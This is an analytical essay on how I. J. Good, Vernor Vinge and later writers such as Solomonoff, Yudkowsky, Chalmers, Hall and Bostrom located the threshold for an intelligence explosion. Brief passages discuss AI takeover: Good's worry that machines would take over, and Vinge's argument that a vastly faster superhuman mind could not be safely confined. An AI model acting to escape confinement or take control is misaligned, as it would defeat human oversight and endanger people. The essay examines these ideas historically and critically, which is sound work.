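# Where I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge said the intelligence explosion begins, and how later writers lowered the threshold

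## What did Good say would start the intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) made the case for it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and set out his own idea of the Singularity, the change he expected to follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Later writers took up both ideas, and several said the process would begin with much weaker machines. The threshold is the ability a machine must have for the explosion to begin. Judging how near an explosion is, or whether one is already under way, requires choosing a threshold first.

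Part of the disagreement is over the word "start", which can refer to at least three events: AI begins to help people improve AI, for instance by writing some of the code; improvement stops depending on human researchers; or a machine surpasses humans, either at AI research or at everything. These events could be years apart and need not happen in that order. A machine could surpass the best human researcher and still need people to build its hardware, while a large group of mediocre machines might keep improving themselves, slowly, without any people involved.

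Good came to the subject from codebreaking and statistics. He took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and that year joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he worked under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, identifies Turing as the source of the Bayesian approach to statistics that Good defended for the rest of his life. But Good told the statistician David Banks, in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), that his 1965 paper was prompted by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb and by the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that IBM had asked him to evaluate.

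Most of the paper is about brains. Hebb had proposed that a single element of consciousness corresponds to a large group of neurons, a "cell assembly", that is active as a unit for up to half a second. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which typically stay active for about ten seconds after an assembly breaks up and influence which assembly fires next. He suggested that a statement's meaning to a listener lies in the subassemblies it leaves active. He thought the theory would be of practical use because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. The paper runs to about fifty pages before its references, and the explosion takes up one paragraph of a four-page section. Good wrote only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the machines that would come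 after the first one.

### The argument of 1965

Good's paragraph opens by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a very high bar, because the machine has to beat even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin.

Good then adds his one premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore far surpass every human designer of machines, and Good concludes that it could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it ...". The filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent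 machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition.

Being better than any human at design does not by itself mean being able to design something better than oneself. But if people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, as a far better designer, should be able to design a better one. An explosion takes more than one such round. The second machine has to be able to produce a third that is better again, and so on for long enough to matter. Good gives no argument that this would happen and says only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out assumptions under which the sequence would continue.

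Good also considered that a machine might be able to design a better one but choose not to. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this would stop the process, since such a machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". So the explosion he had in mind could come from a single machine that keeps rebuilding itself as well as from a series of separate machines.

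Good's conclusion depends on only one ability in his definition, skill at designing machines. A machine could be far better than any engineer at designing computers and their programs, but hopeless at poetry, chess and diplomacy. It would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, because many people could beat it at those other intellectual activities. But it could still design a better machine, and if its successors could do the same, the explosion would proceed in the same way.

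Skill at designing machines may depend on other kinds of intelligence, and Good's paper offers some support for this. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language with great facility, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and he thought it "very possible" that natural language is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. If he was right, a brilliant designer of machines would also have to be good with language, so the threshold would include more than engineering skill. It would still be well below outperforming every human at everything, and Good's argument as he states it does not rely on this guess about what design takes in practice.

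Good's argument, if it works, shows that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but not that one is required. A lesser machine might start the explosion first, and nothing in Good's paragraph rules this out.

This is easy to miss because elsewhere in the paper Good writes as if the threshold were sharp. In the introduction he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, which suggests that people do the designing up to the threshold and machines do it from then on. He expected this to happen but gives no argument that it must. On this account, progress stops depending on human researchers as soon as a machine surpasses humans, and AI that only helps its makers belongs to the period before that.

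### Bowden's objection and the human level

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that a machine as intelligent as a man would not be worth building, because people can produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities would cost more than it was worth, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

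On this view, human level is a short stage that builders pass through on the way to something else. Good measures its length in money and does not say how long the step would take. He also does not explain the factor of two. The only cost he works out in any detail is for simulating all the neurons of a brain, "and of a whole man", which he puts at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. Doubling that figure would add another hundred billion dollars.

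A later section of the paper, on how babies learn, gives some indirect support. Good thought a newborn's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds was not much more remarkable than what lower animals achieve, but more remarkable than anything later in the child's intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle in building an ultraintelligent machine will be to build one "with the intelligence of an ape". The hardest work would then come well below human level, and the step from an ordinary person's intelligence to ultraintelligence would be small by comparison. Good presents this as his opinion, and the paper contains no evidence a reader could use to check it.

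Good's reply to Bowden also leaves open who would get from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one. If human engineers do it by spending twice as much, the human-level machine is a milestone in their project and contributes nothing. If the human-level machine helps to design its successor, AI is already improving AI before anything ultraintelligent exists, and the explosion may have a lower starting point than the definition suggests. Good does not choose between these possibilities. He did not have to in order to answer Bowden, because either way it would be a mistake to judge the project by the value of a machine that merely equals a man.

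### Before the threshold

Good expected that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership. The mathematician Max Newman, who ran the section at Bletchley Park where Good worked, had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Good thought a chess player could already benefit from using one this way. The machine would supply speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the human would supply imagination, although he added that a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, and that what looks like imagination to an amateur is often routine to a master.

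These partnerships are the nearest thing in the paper to AI that helps to improve AI. Good predicted that by about 1980 their feats would encourage "the donation of large grants for further development", so they would help to bring about the ultraintelligent machine by attracting funding. He does not say that they would speed up its design, but he does not rule it out, and a mathematician aided by a machine would presumably be better at designing machines.

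Since the machine would be expensive, Good also estimated its value. The economist C. F. Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100 billion, and Good turned this into a unit, the keynes. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine must by definition be worth far more. Because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested a value of one megakeynes, or £100,000 trillion. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

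Good said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because it might make the human race redundant. Even so, he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", since international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. This did not change his account of how the intelligence explosion would start.

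In his conclusions, Good also called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The century ended without one, so his forecast was wrong, but his argument about what such a machine would do does not depend on when it is built.

### The lecture of 1959

Good had described the explosion some years earlier, with a different starting point. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, which IBM issued as a report the following June. Most of the report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), is about neurons and the Perceptron. On its last page of text, Good writes that once people have designed a machine that is "good enough, say at a cost of $100,000,000", they can set it to work designing an even better one,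 and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur".

The only sensible reading of "good enough" is good enough to design a better machine. The machine's designs must be better than the machine itself, but it need not match or beat a human at anything. This is close to the least that could start the process, and it makes the first step of the argument almost trivial, because the ability to design a better machine is already assumed. The difficulty is in the later rounds, where each new machine must also be good enough to design a better one. The 1965 definition instead requires a machine far beyond every human. It is much easier to believe that such a machine could keep the process going, but a reader who waits for it may overlook an explosion that begins with a lesser one.

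Of the three events, the lecture is about the point where improvement no longer depends on human researchers. Good says people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. The machines may well surpass people soon afterwards, but he does not make that a condition.

Good also said in the lecture that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that researchers should keep working on simulating intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Presumably he meant that such programs would be of some use long before a mechanical brain was, so machine intelligence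 would arrive gradually. He did not say what the critical size was, or whether it depended on the number of components or on something else.

The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase ten years before. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes lectures of 1949 in which von Neumann described a critical size for automata that build other automata. Below that size, each machine can produce only simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Von Neumann's threshold, like the one in Good's lecture, depends on how a machine compares with the machines it builds, not with humans. Muehlhauser also quotes Turing, who said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". There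 too the process starts before machines overtake humans. Muehlhauser nonetheless dates the idea of the intelligence explosion to Good's lecture, which seems fair, because von Neumann's subject was the complexity of automata and Turing, in the lines quoted, does not say that machines would design better machines.

In the lecture, Good forecast that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 13 to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989. The forecast assumed that such a brain would be built within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) reads this as a prediction of an intelligence explosion within a few decades. Good's forecast mentions only a useful brain, but the reading holds up because he thought a mechanical brain would probably not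 be useful until it was close to the critical size, so the two would probably arrive at about the same time.

By 1965, Good had replaced the machine that was "good enough" with one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. His paragraph on the explosion no longer mentions a critical size, a short transition or the price of $100 million. His forecast had also become looser, allowing the rest of the century for it to come true. In the lecture, he had said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but in the paper people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it. The mechanism was still a machine that designs a better machine. Good cites the lecture in the 1965 paragraph as an earlier statement of the intelligence explosion, but does not mention there that he has raised the threshold.

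## What did Vinge say would start the Singularity?

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He later said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a short column about it in the magazine *Omni*. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon "create intelligences greater than our own", after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Vinge thought this was already a problem for writers, because nobody could set a believable story more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between.

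He gave the full argument ten years later at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he predicted that the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence" would cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Such entities include Good's machine, but also other kinds.

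### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways the Singularity could start. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

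A machine crosses the threshold by itself only on the first route. The second and third include people, and the fourth needs no intelligent machine. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was very likely an easier route than AI, because building on the human mind should be simpler than working out what the mind is and then making another. He thought the Internet was moving fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else. In *Singularity*, a message to an online discussion of his idea, Vinge (1998) ranked four outcomes he would bet on. The first was a sudden change arising from networks of many small processors, and none of the four was AI on its own.

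The threshold is harder to locate if the superhuman intelligence can include people. Vinge wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He plainly did not think the Singularity had already happened, so beating an unaided human on a test cannot be enough to start it, but he never says what would be. Groups raise the same problem. In one version, humanity and its technology together form the superhuman being, and Vinge recalled in his 1998 message that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this had happened centuries ago.

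### From human level to superhuman

Vinge's argument about computers starts at human-level intelligence. Most of the controversy in 1993 was over whether a machine could equal a human mind. Vinge wrote that if it could, there was "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". In a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, he called this step "only a small leap". He argued that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities in even less time.

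Vinge argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals.

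The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and objected that history does not fit. He argued that progress accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers then became vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Even if the claim were true, he added, Vinge would still have to say how much extra progress a given increase in speed brings.

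Vinge could accept Hanson's first example, which shows that something other than speed matters. The second is a weaker objection than it seems, because faster computers sped up only part of the work. People still had to decide what to simulate and what to do with the results, and Vinge is talking about minds that could do all of it. But then the analogy does little to locate the threshold, since computers far below human level already run some simulations faster than any brain, and Vinge's argument requires a machine that can also choose which questions to study and use the results.

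### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman mind is of human quality but runs faster. He used the idea to argue that nobody could safely confine such a mind, because if it thought a million times faster than its captors, it would have about 19,000 years to plan for every week that passed outside. A strongly superhuman mind differs in quality, which Vinge found hard to describe. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight, and clearly expected the answer to be no.

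The weak form explains why the step up from human level could be short, since it requires only faster hardware and not a better kind of mind. Vinge also expected the software to be the tricky part, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He does not spell it out, but it follows that there would be spare computing power from the start, and a machine with a human-quality mind could outpace every human almost as soon as it worked.

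In 1998 Vinge wrote that speeding up uploads, which are copies of human minds that run on computers, would give only weak superhumanity. The uploads would not become much greater "within themselves", but to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". A human-level machine can therefore cross his threshold just by running faster.

Whether a human-level machine would then set off a runaway is less certain. Suppose it equals its designers and thinks a thousand times faster. It could do nearly three years of their thinking in a day, and they have just shown that thinking of this quality can produce a human-level machine. That is a good reason to expect rapid improvement, although experiments and chip factories would still run at their usual pace. But the machine would have to match its designers, who are presumably much better at this work than most people. A very fast copy of an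 average person might be stuck in the same way as the dog. Vinge writes of "human equivalence" without specifying what level of human ability he means.

### Automation on the way to the threshold

Vinge expected warning signs before the Singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite and finally bringing the technological unemployment that people had long predicted. Ideas would also spread faster. He thought that since he began writing, the time a new idea took to reach the wider culture had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

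Vinge also expected people to achieve more by working with computers. Chess programs could already beat almost all humans, and he wanted tournaments to admit teams of a human and a program, to see whether the two could play better together than the program alone. Good had placed such partnerships before the threshold, but Vinge thought a close enough partnership could cross it.

Vinge treats the spread of automation as a symptom of the approaching Singularity, but automating hardware design may also be a condition for it. He raised this when he considered what would happen if the Singularity never came. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of the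 day might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work that further progress required. They would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

On this account, if the brain is as powerful as that minority thought, machines well below human level have to take over much of the work of designing machines. If it is not, people might reach the necessary hardware with the design tools they already have. Vinge does not count such help as the start of the Singularity in either case. Dating the start from when computers begin to improve computers would put it much earlier than he does.

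In notes he wrote in 2003, published with a reprint of the essay as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest objection, which was that people might have enough raw computing power and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He offered a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, so every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he said that if software stops improving, research in physics and materials science will flounder, and hardware will level off as well.

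### How Vinge's threshold differs from Good's

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge said the Singularity would start with greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a machine or an enhanced human. Unlike Good, he did not say how far it had to surpass human intelligence, or that it had to do so in every intellectual activity. He did not mention that this threshold was lower than Good's. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway", but criticized him for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences, since the machine Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

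Good's threshold also marks the start of an intelligence explosion, whereas Vinge calls the creation of superhuman intelligence itself the Singularity and expects a runaway to follow. Largely for this reason, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) placed them in separate schools. He assigned Vinge to the "Event Horizon" school, which holds that people cannot predict what minds smarter than their own will do, and Good to the "Intelligence Explosion" school, which is about intelligence improving itself. Vinge's 1993 essay does not fit this division neatly, because at different points it calls both superhumanity and the intellectual runaway "the essence of the Singularity". But when Vinge reduced his idea to two claims in 1998, he left out the runaway and said only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would make further progress harder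 to understand.

Good's 1965 paragraph gives no timetable for the explosion. Vinge expected events to move very fast, and wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were just adjusting some parameters. In his 2003 notes, he also allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century, rather than a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) added that in a soft takeoff people might disagree about exactly when the transition began.

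Vinge still took a fast Singularity seriously. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay in which he imagined an experiment transforming the world within hours. He based this partly on how quickly malicious software can spread, and partly on how much faster early humans could change things than other animals. Neither comparison gives much reason to expect a change within hours. A computer worm spreads by copying itself, without becoming more intelligent, and the rise of humans was fast only by the standards of evolution.

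### The 2007 definition and the forecast

In a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) began by defining the Singularity as the point when people create, or become, creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The word "every" brings him much closer to Good, since a machine that outdid people only at scientific research would no longer qualify. He still does not require these creatures to surpass humans by a wide margin, and "or become" means that people could still reach this level themselves.

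It is unclear whether Vinge meant to raise the threshold. He offered the definition "just for the record" before turning to his main subject, and he didn't explain the wording. Less than two years earlier, he had spoken only of creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans. But he used the 2007 wording again in 2010, so it was probably deliberate. If he meant it, an intelligence explosion could be well under way before the Singularity, just as one could begin before any machine met Good's definition.

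Vinge did not change his argument in the rest of the talk. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He also imagined that it might not happen, and that elderly nerds in care homes in 2040 would be asking where it was. He thought the plausible reason would be that nobody had worked out how to write the software.

His forecast did not change either. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily for decades. He called the range reasonable in 2003, and Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he was keeping to the same schedule. In 1993 he had also predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023, but he offered the range as the more specific forecast. As of December 2026, the range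 has four years left. Anyone who checks the forecast at the end of 2030 will have to choose a definition, because a machine somewhat more intelligent than people could satisfy his 1993 definition, but his 2007 definition also requires the machine to write better novels than his.

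## Does the argument need a machine above human level?

Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993 both said the intelligence explosion begins with intelligence greater than human. Later writers had it begin with machines that only equal people, or fall well short of them. But Good had already required only a machine good enough to design a better one in his 1959 lecture, so the threshold did not fall steadily.

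### Machines equal to people

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a series of milestones for the field. One was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, which he expected a few years before a machine with near-human ability to solve problems in fields such as mathematics and science. He called the self-improving machine "a critical point", but he placed the start of the runaway later, when machines can do the work of computer scientists.

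Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that this rate of progress is proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once money can buy artificial computer scientists, they make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machines, and A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because the growth rate of c increases with c², c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R.

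Solomonoff began his calculation at the point when $100 million would buy ten thousand human-equivalent machines, enough to match the whole computer science community. If people then spent $10 million a year, the variable c in his equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. He thought this meant the equations break down, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

Since c is a total, a larger number of weaker machines would have the same effect in the equations if their work added up. It might not, just as a thousand people who cannot program cannot do the work of one programmer. Human-level machines avoid this problem because each can do a whole job.

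Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in a 1996 essay, in a passage that Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. If the designers are human-level programs running on the latest computers, they finish each two years of work in half the time the last took, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. This "speed explosion" doesn't require any machine to be cleverer than a person.

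Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doubling time. William Kitchen (1996) replied that speed alone would be enough once machines roughly equalled people, but he objected that computers were already helping to design computers, through simulators and layout tools, so the past rate of progress already included some feedback. He expected intelligent machines, at most, to shorten the doubling time, which would then stay constant.

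Yudkowsky (1998) later told the same correspondents that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of a later debate with Hanson, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018 and rejected the idea that this would make chip progress ten times faster. The speed explosion needs human-level machines because they replace the engineers as well as their tools.

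### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers separated speed from intelligence and rebuilt Good's argument around intelligence. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

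People could take the step from AI to AI+ themselves, so machines would have to take over the design work only after that. Chalmers thought that whoever builds a human-level machine will probably have used a method they can extend, for example by improving a learning algorithm. Brain emulation may be an exception, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent.

From there Chalmers argues by mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent by at least δ, and every later machine can do the same, then enough steps will lead to AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, so that the steps cannot shrink to nothing. The sequence need not continue forever, since a hundred steps might be enough.

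The induction works only if each machine can take the next step. Chalmers gets this from his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can create a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, that machine can design a system 10% better than the best system people could design, and so at least 10% better than itself. Good's argument lacks this assumption, which the later rounds of his explosion need.

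This step does not depend on human-level intelligence. Humans appear in the argument as AI₀, the creators of the first AI+, but another system could fill that role. Chalmers accepts this and writes that the path to AI++ "need not start at the human level". A far less intelligent system would be enough if it could improve itself or design something better, and if its successors could too. He is not convinced that such systems will exist, because humans are the clearest example of a system with this capacity. But in 2010 even the human ability to create an AI+ was a prediction, because nobody had built one.

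Chalmers then showed that the argument does not need general intelligence. It needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, G, such that people can create a system with more G than they have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming ability. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability will explode, however good or bad the machines are at everything else.

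The explosion can then start once a system can create something with more G than it has itself, which is close to the condition in Good's 1959 lecture. But an explosion in programming ability might not improve other abilities much. Chalmers thought it an open question how closely they would follow, though he expected skilled designers to be able to build systems that have them.

### Starting at half of human level

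Suppose a system has half the design ability of the people who built it, whose ability we'll call human level. Each generation might be 10% better than the last, or the gain might halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns.

| Generation | Constant 10% gains | Gains that halve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% of human level | 50% of human level |
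| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60.5% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 107.2% | 60.6% |

If its gains stay constant, the system passes human level in the eighth generation and keeps improving, but if they halve each generation, it levels off near 61% of human level. The starting level matters much less than whether the gains hold. A system that starts at a tenth of human level passes it in 25 generations if the gains hold at 10%, while one that starts at human level stalls about 21% above it if they halve.

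In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the return on each step the central question. He compared it with k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi got the first reactor to a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. Yudkowsky used the comparison only to show that a small difference in returns can separate a process that dies out from one that keeps growing.

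Nobody has established what the returns would be. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects. He notes that Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak support for a long sequence of gains, because comparing people with one another doesn't show whether each further improvement is as easy to find as the last. Chalmers also concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

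In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close by pointing out that a series of ever-smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument rules this out by requiring every gain to be at least δ. This answers McDermott's logical point but leaves open whether real machines could keep making gains of that size.

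Chalmers also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could teach even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. It probably fails partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would make further gains harder. Unlike a teacher, an AI designer can change the machine's equivalent of the brain, but this does not guarantee that the gains will continue.

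The example also leaves out how long each generation takes. Eight generations would take eight years if each lasted a year, and under two months if each lasted a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this generation time a neglected parameter with a pivotal role. It also finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's equations, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without having such a date.

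### How low could the start be?

The example assumes that returns do not depend on the system's level. In practice, a weak system might be unable to find any improvements, and then the starting level would matter a great deal.

Yudkowsky has long argued that the explosion could start at a low level. His term "seed AI" means an AI built to improve itself, which may begin well below human level. In 2013 he restated Good's thesis as a claim about a "sufficiently advanced" machine intelligence, and wrote that Good's condition "seems sufficient, but far more than necessary". Like "good enough" in Good's lecture, "sufficiently advanced" does not identify a level, so Yudkowsky tried to set limits on where it could be.

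Yudkowsky put natural selection at the low end. It has no foresight and cannot write a paper on computer science, but it still produced human beings, so designing a human-level mind does not in principle take much intelligence. Natural selection did need a lot of trial and error, and he cites an estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Programs that imitate evolution had far less computing power than that, and they had not set off an intelligence explosion.

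At the high end, he imagined a machine with the mind of John von Neumann that could work much faster than a person and on many things at once. If that machine could not build something better than itself, he argued, people could not either. His best guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) but significantly less than a sped-up von Neumann. He admitted that this guess rested mostly on ignorance.

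A machine between those limits might make cruder improvements than a human computer scientist but many more of them, and use each one immediately to look for the next. Natural selection could not use its improvements this way. It produced *Homo erectus*, an early human species, but did not use *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation. Yudkowsky also suggested that a machine with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be exceptionally good at programming, as chess programs are at chess. This is a fair reply to Chalmers's doubt, because less intelligent animals, which cannot design minds, were not built to program.

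Yudkowsky also took the opposite possibility seriously. He wrote that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. If AI is like this, people will have to make almost all the improvements until a machine can do computer science about as well as humans can. The threshold would then be close to human level, but only in computer science.

### Programs that ran out of steam

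By then researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) reviewed the attempts, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers had listed self-improvement among their topics. The programs either learned only within a narrow area or "learned" because people programmed them. Douglas Lenat came closest with AM and Eurisko, which appeared to work well at first but then stalled. Solomonoff had already noted that Eurisko succeeded in several areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for improving itself. Some researchers concluded that a machine able to improve itself without limit was impossible, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

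This looks like the column of the table where the gains halve. The failures are good evidence that returns were poor for those programs, but they do not show whether returns would stay poor for more capable ones. Hall thought they might not. He used "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and looked for an example. Chimpanzees are below it, since they will never create even a chimp-level AI. Individual people also seem to be below it, because they do not go through runaway self-improvement. The scientific community, however, has kept learning for centuries with no apparent limit. Hall argued that if people can build a human-level machine, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does.

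Hall concluded that unlimited feedback requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. This threshold is higher than Solomonoff's in one respect, because a research scientist is well above the average person. But the argument for it is thin. Hall chose 140 because he thought a research scientist needs roughly that, and human IQ scores reveal little about a machine that may be brilliant at programming and poor at much else. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the skills AI acquired early.

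### Crossover and the rest of the world

A system may be able to improve itself and still contribute much less than the people improving it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). He used "crossover" for the point after which the improvement comes mainly from the system's own work.

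Crossover depends on how much work others are doing, so it does not correspond to any fixed level of intelligence. Suppose a system does as much useful research as ten people. If a thousand people are also working on it, the system supplies about 1% of the effort and has not reached crossover. If only five people are working on it, the same system supplies two thirds of the effort and is past crossover.

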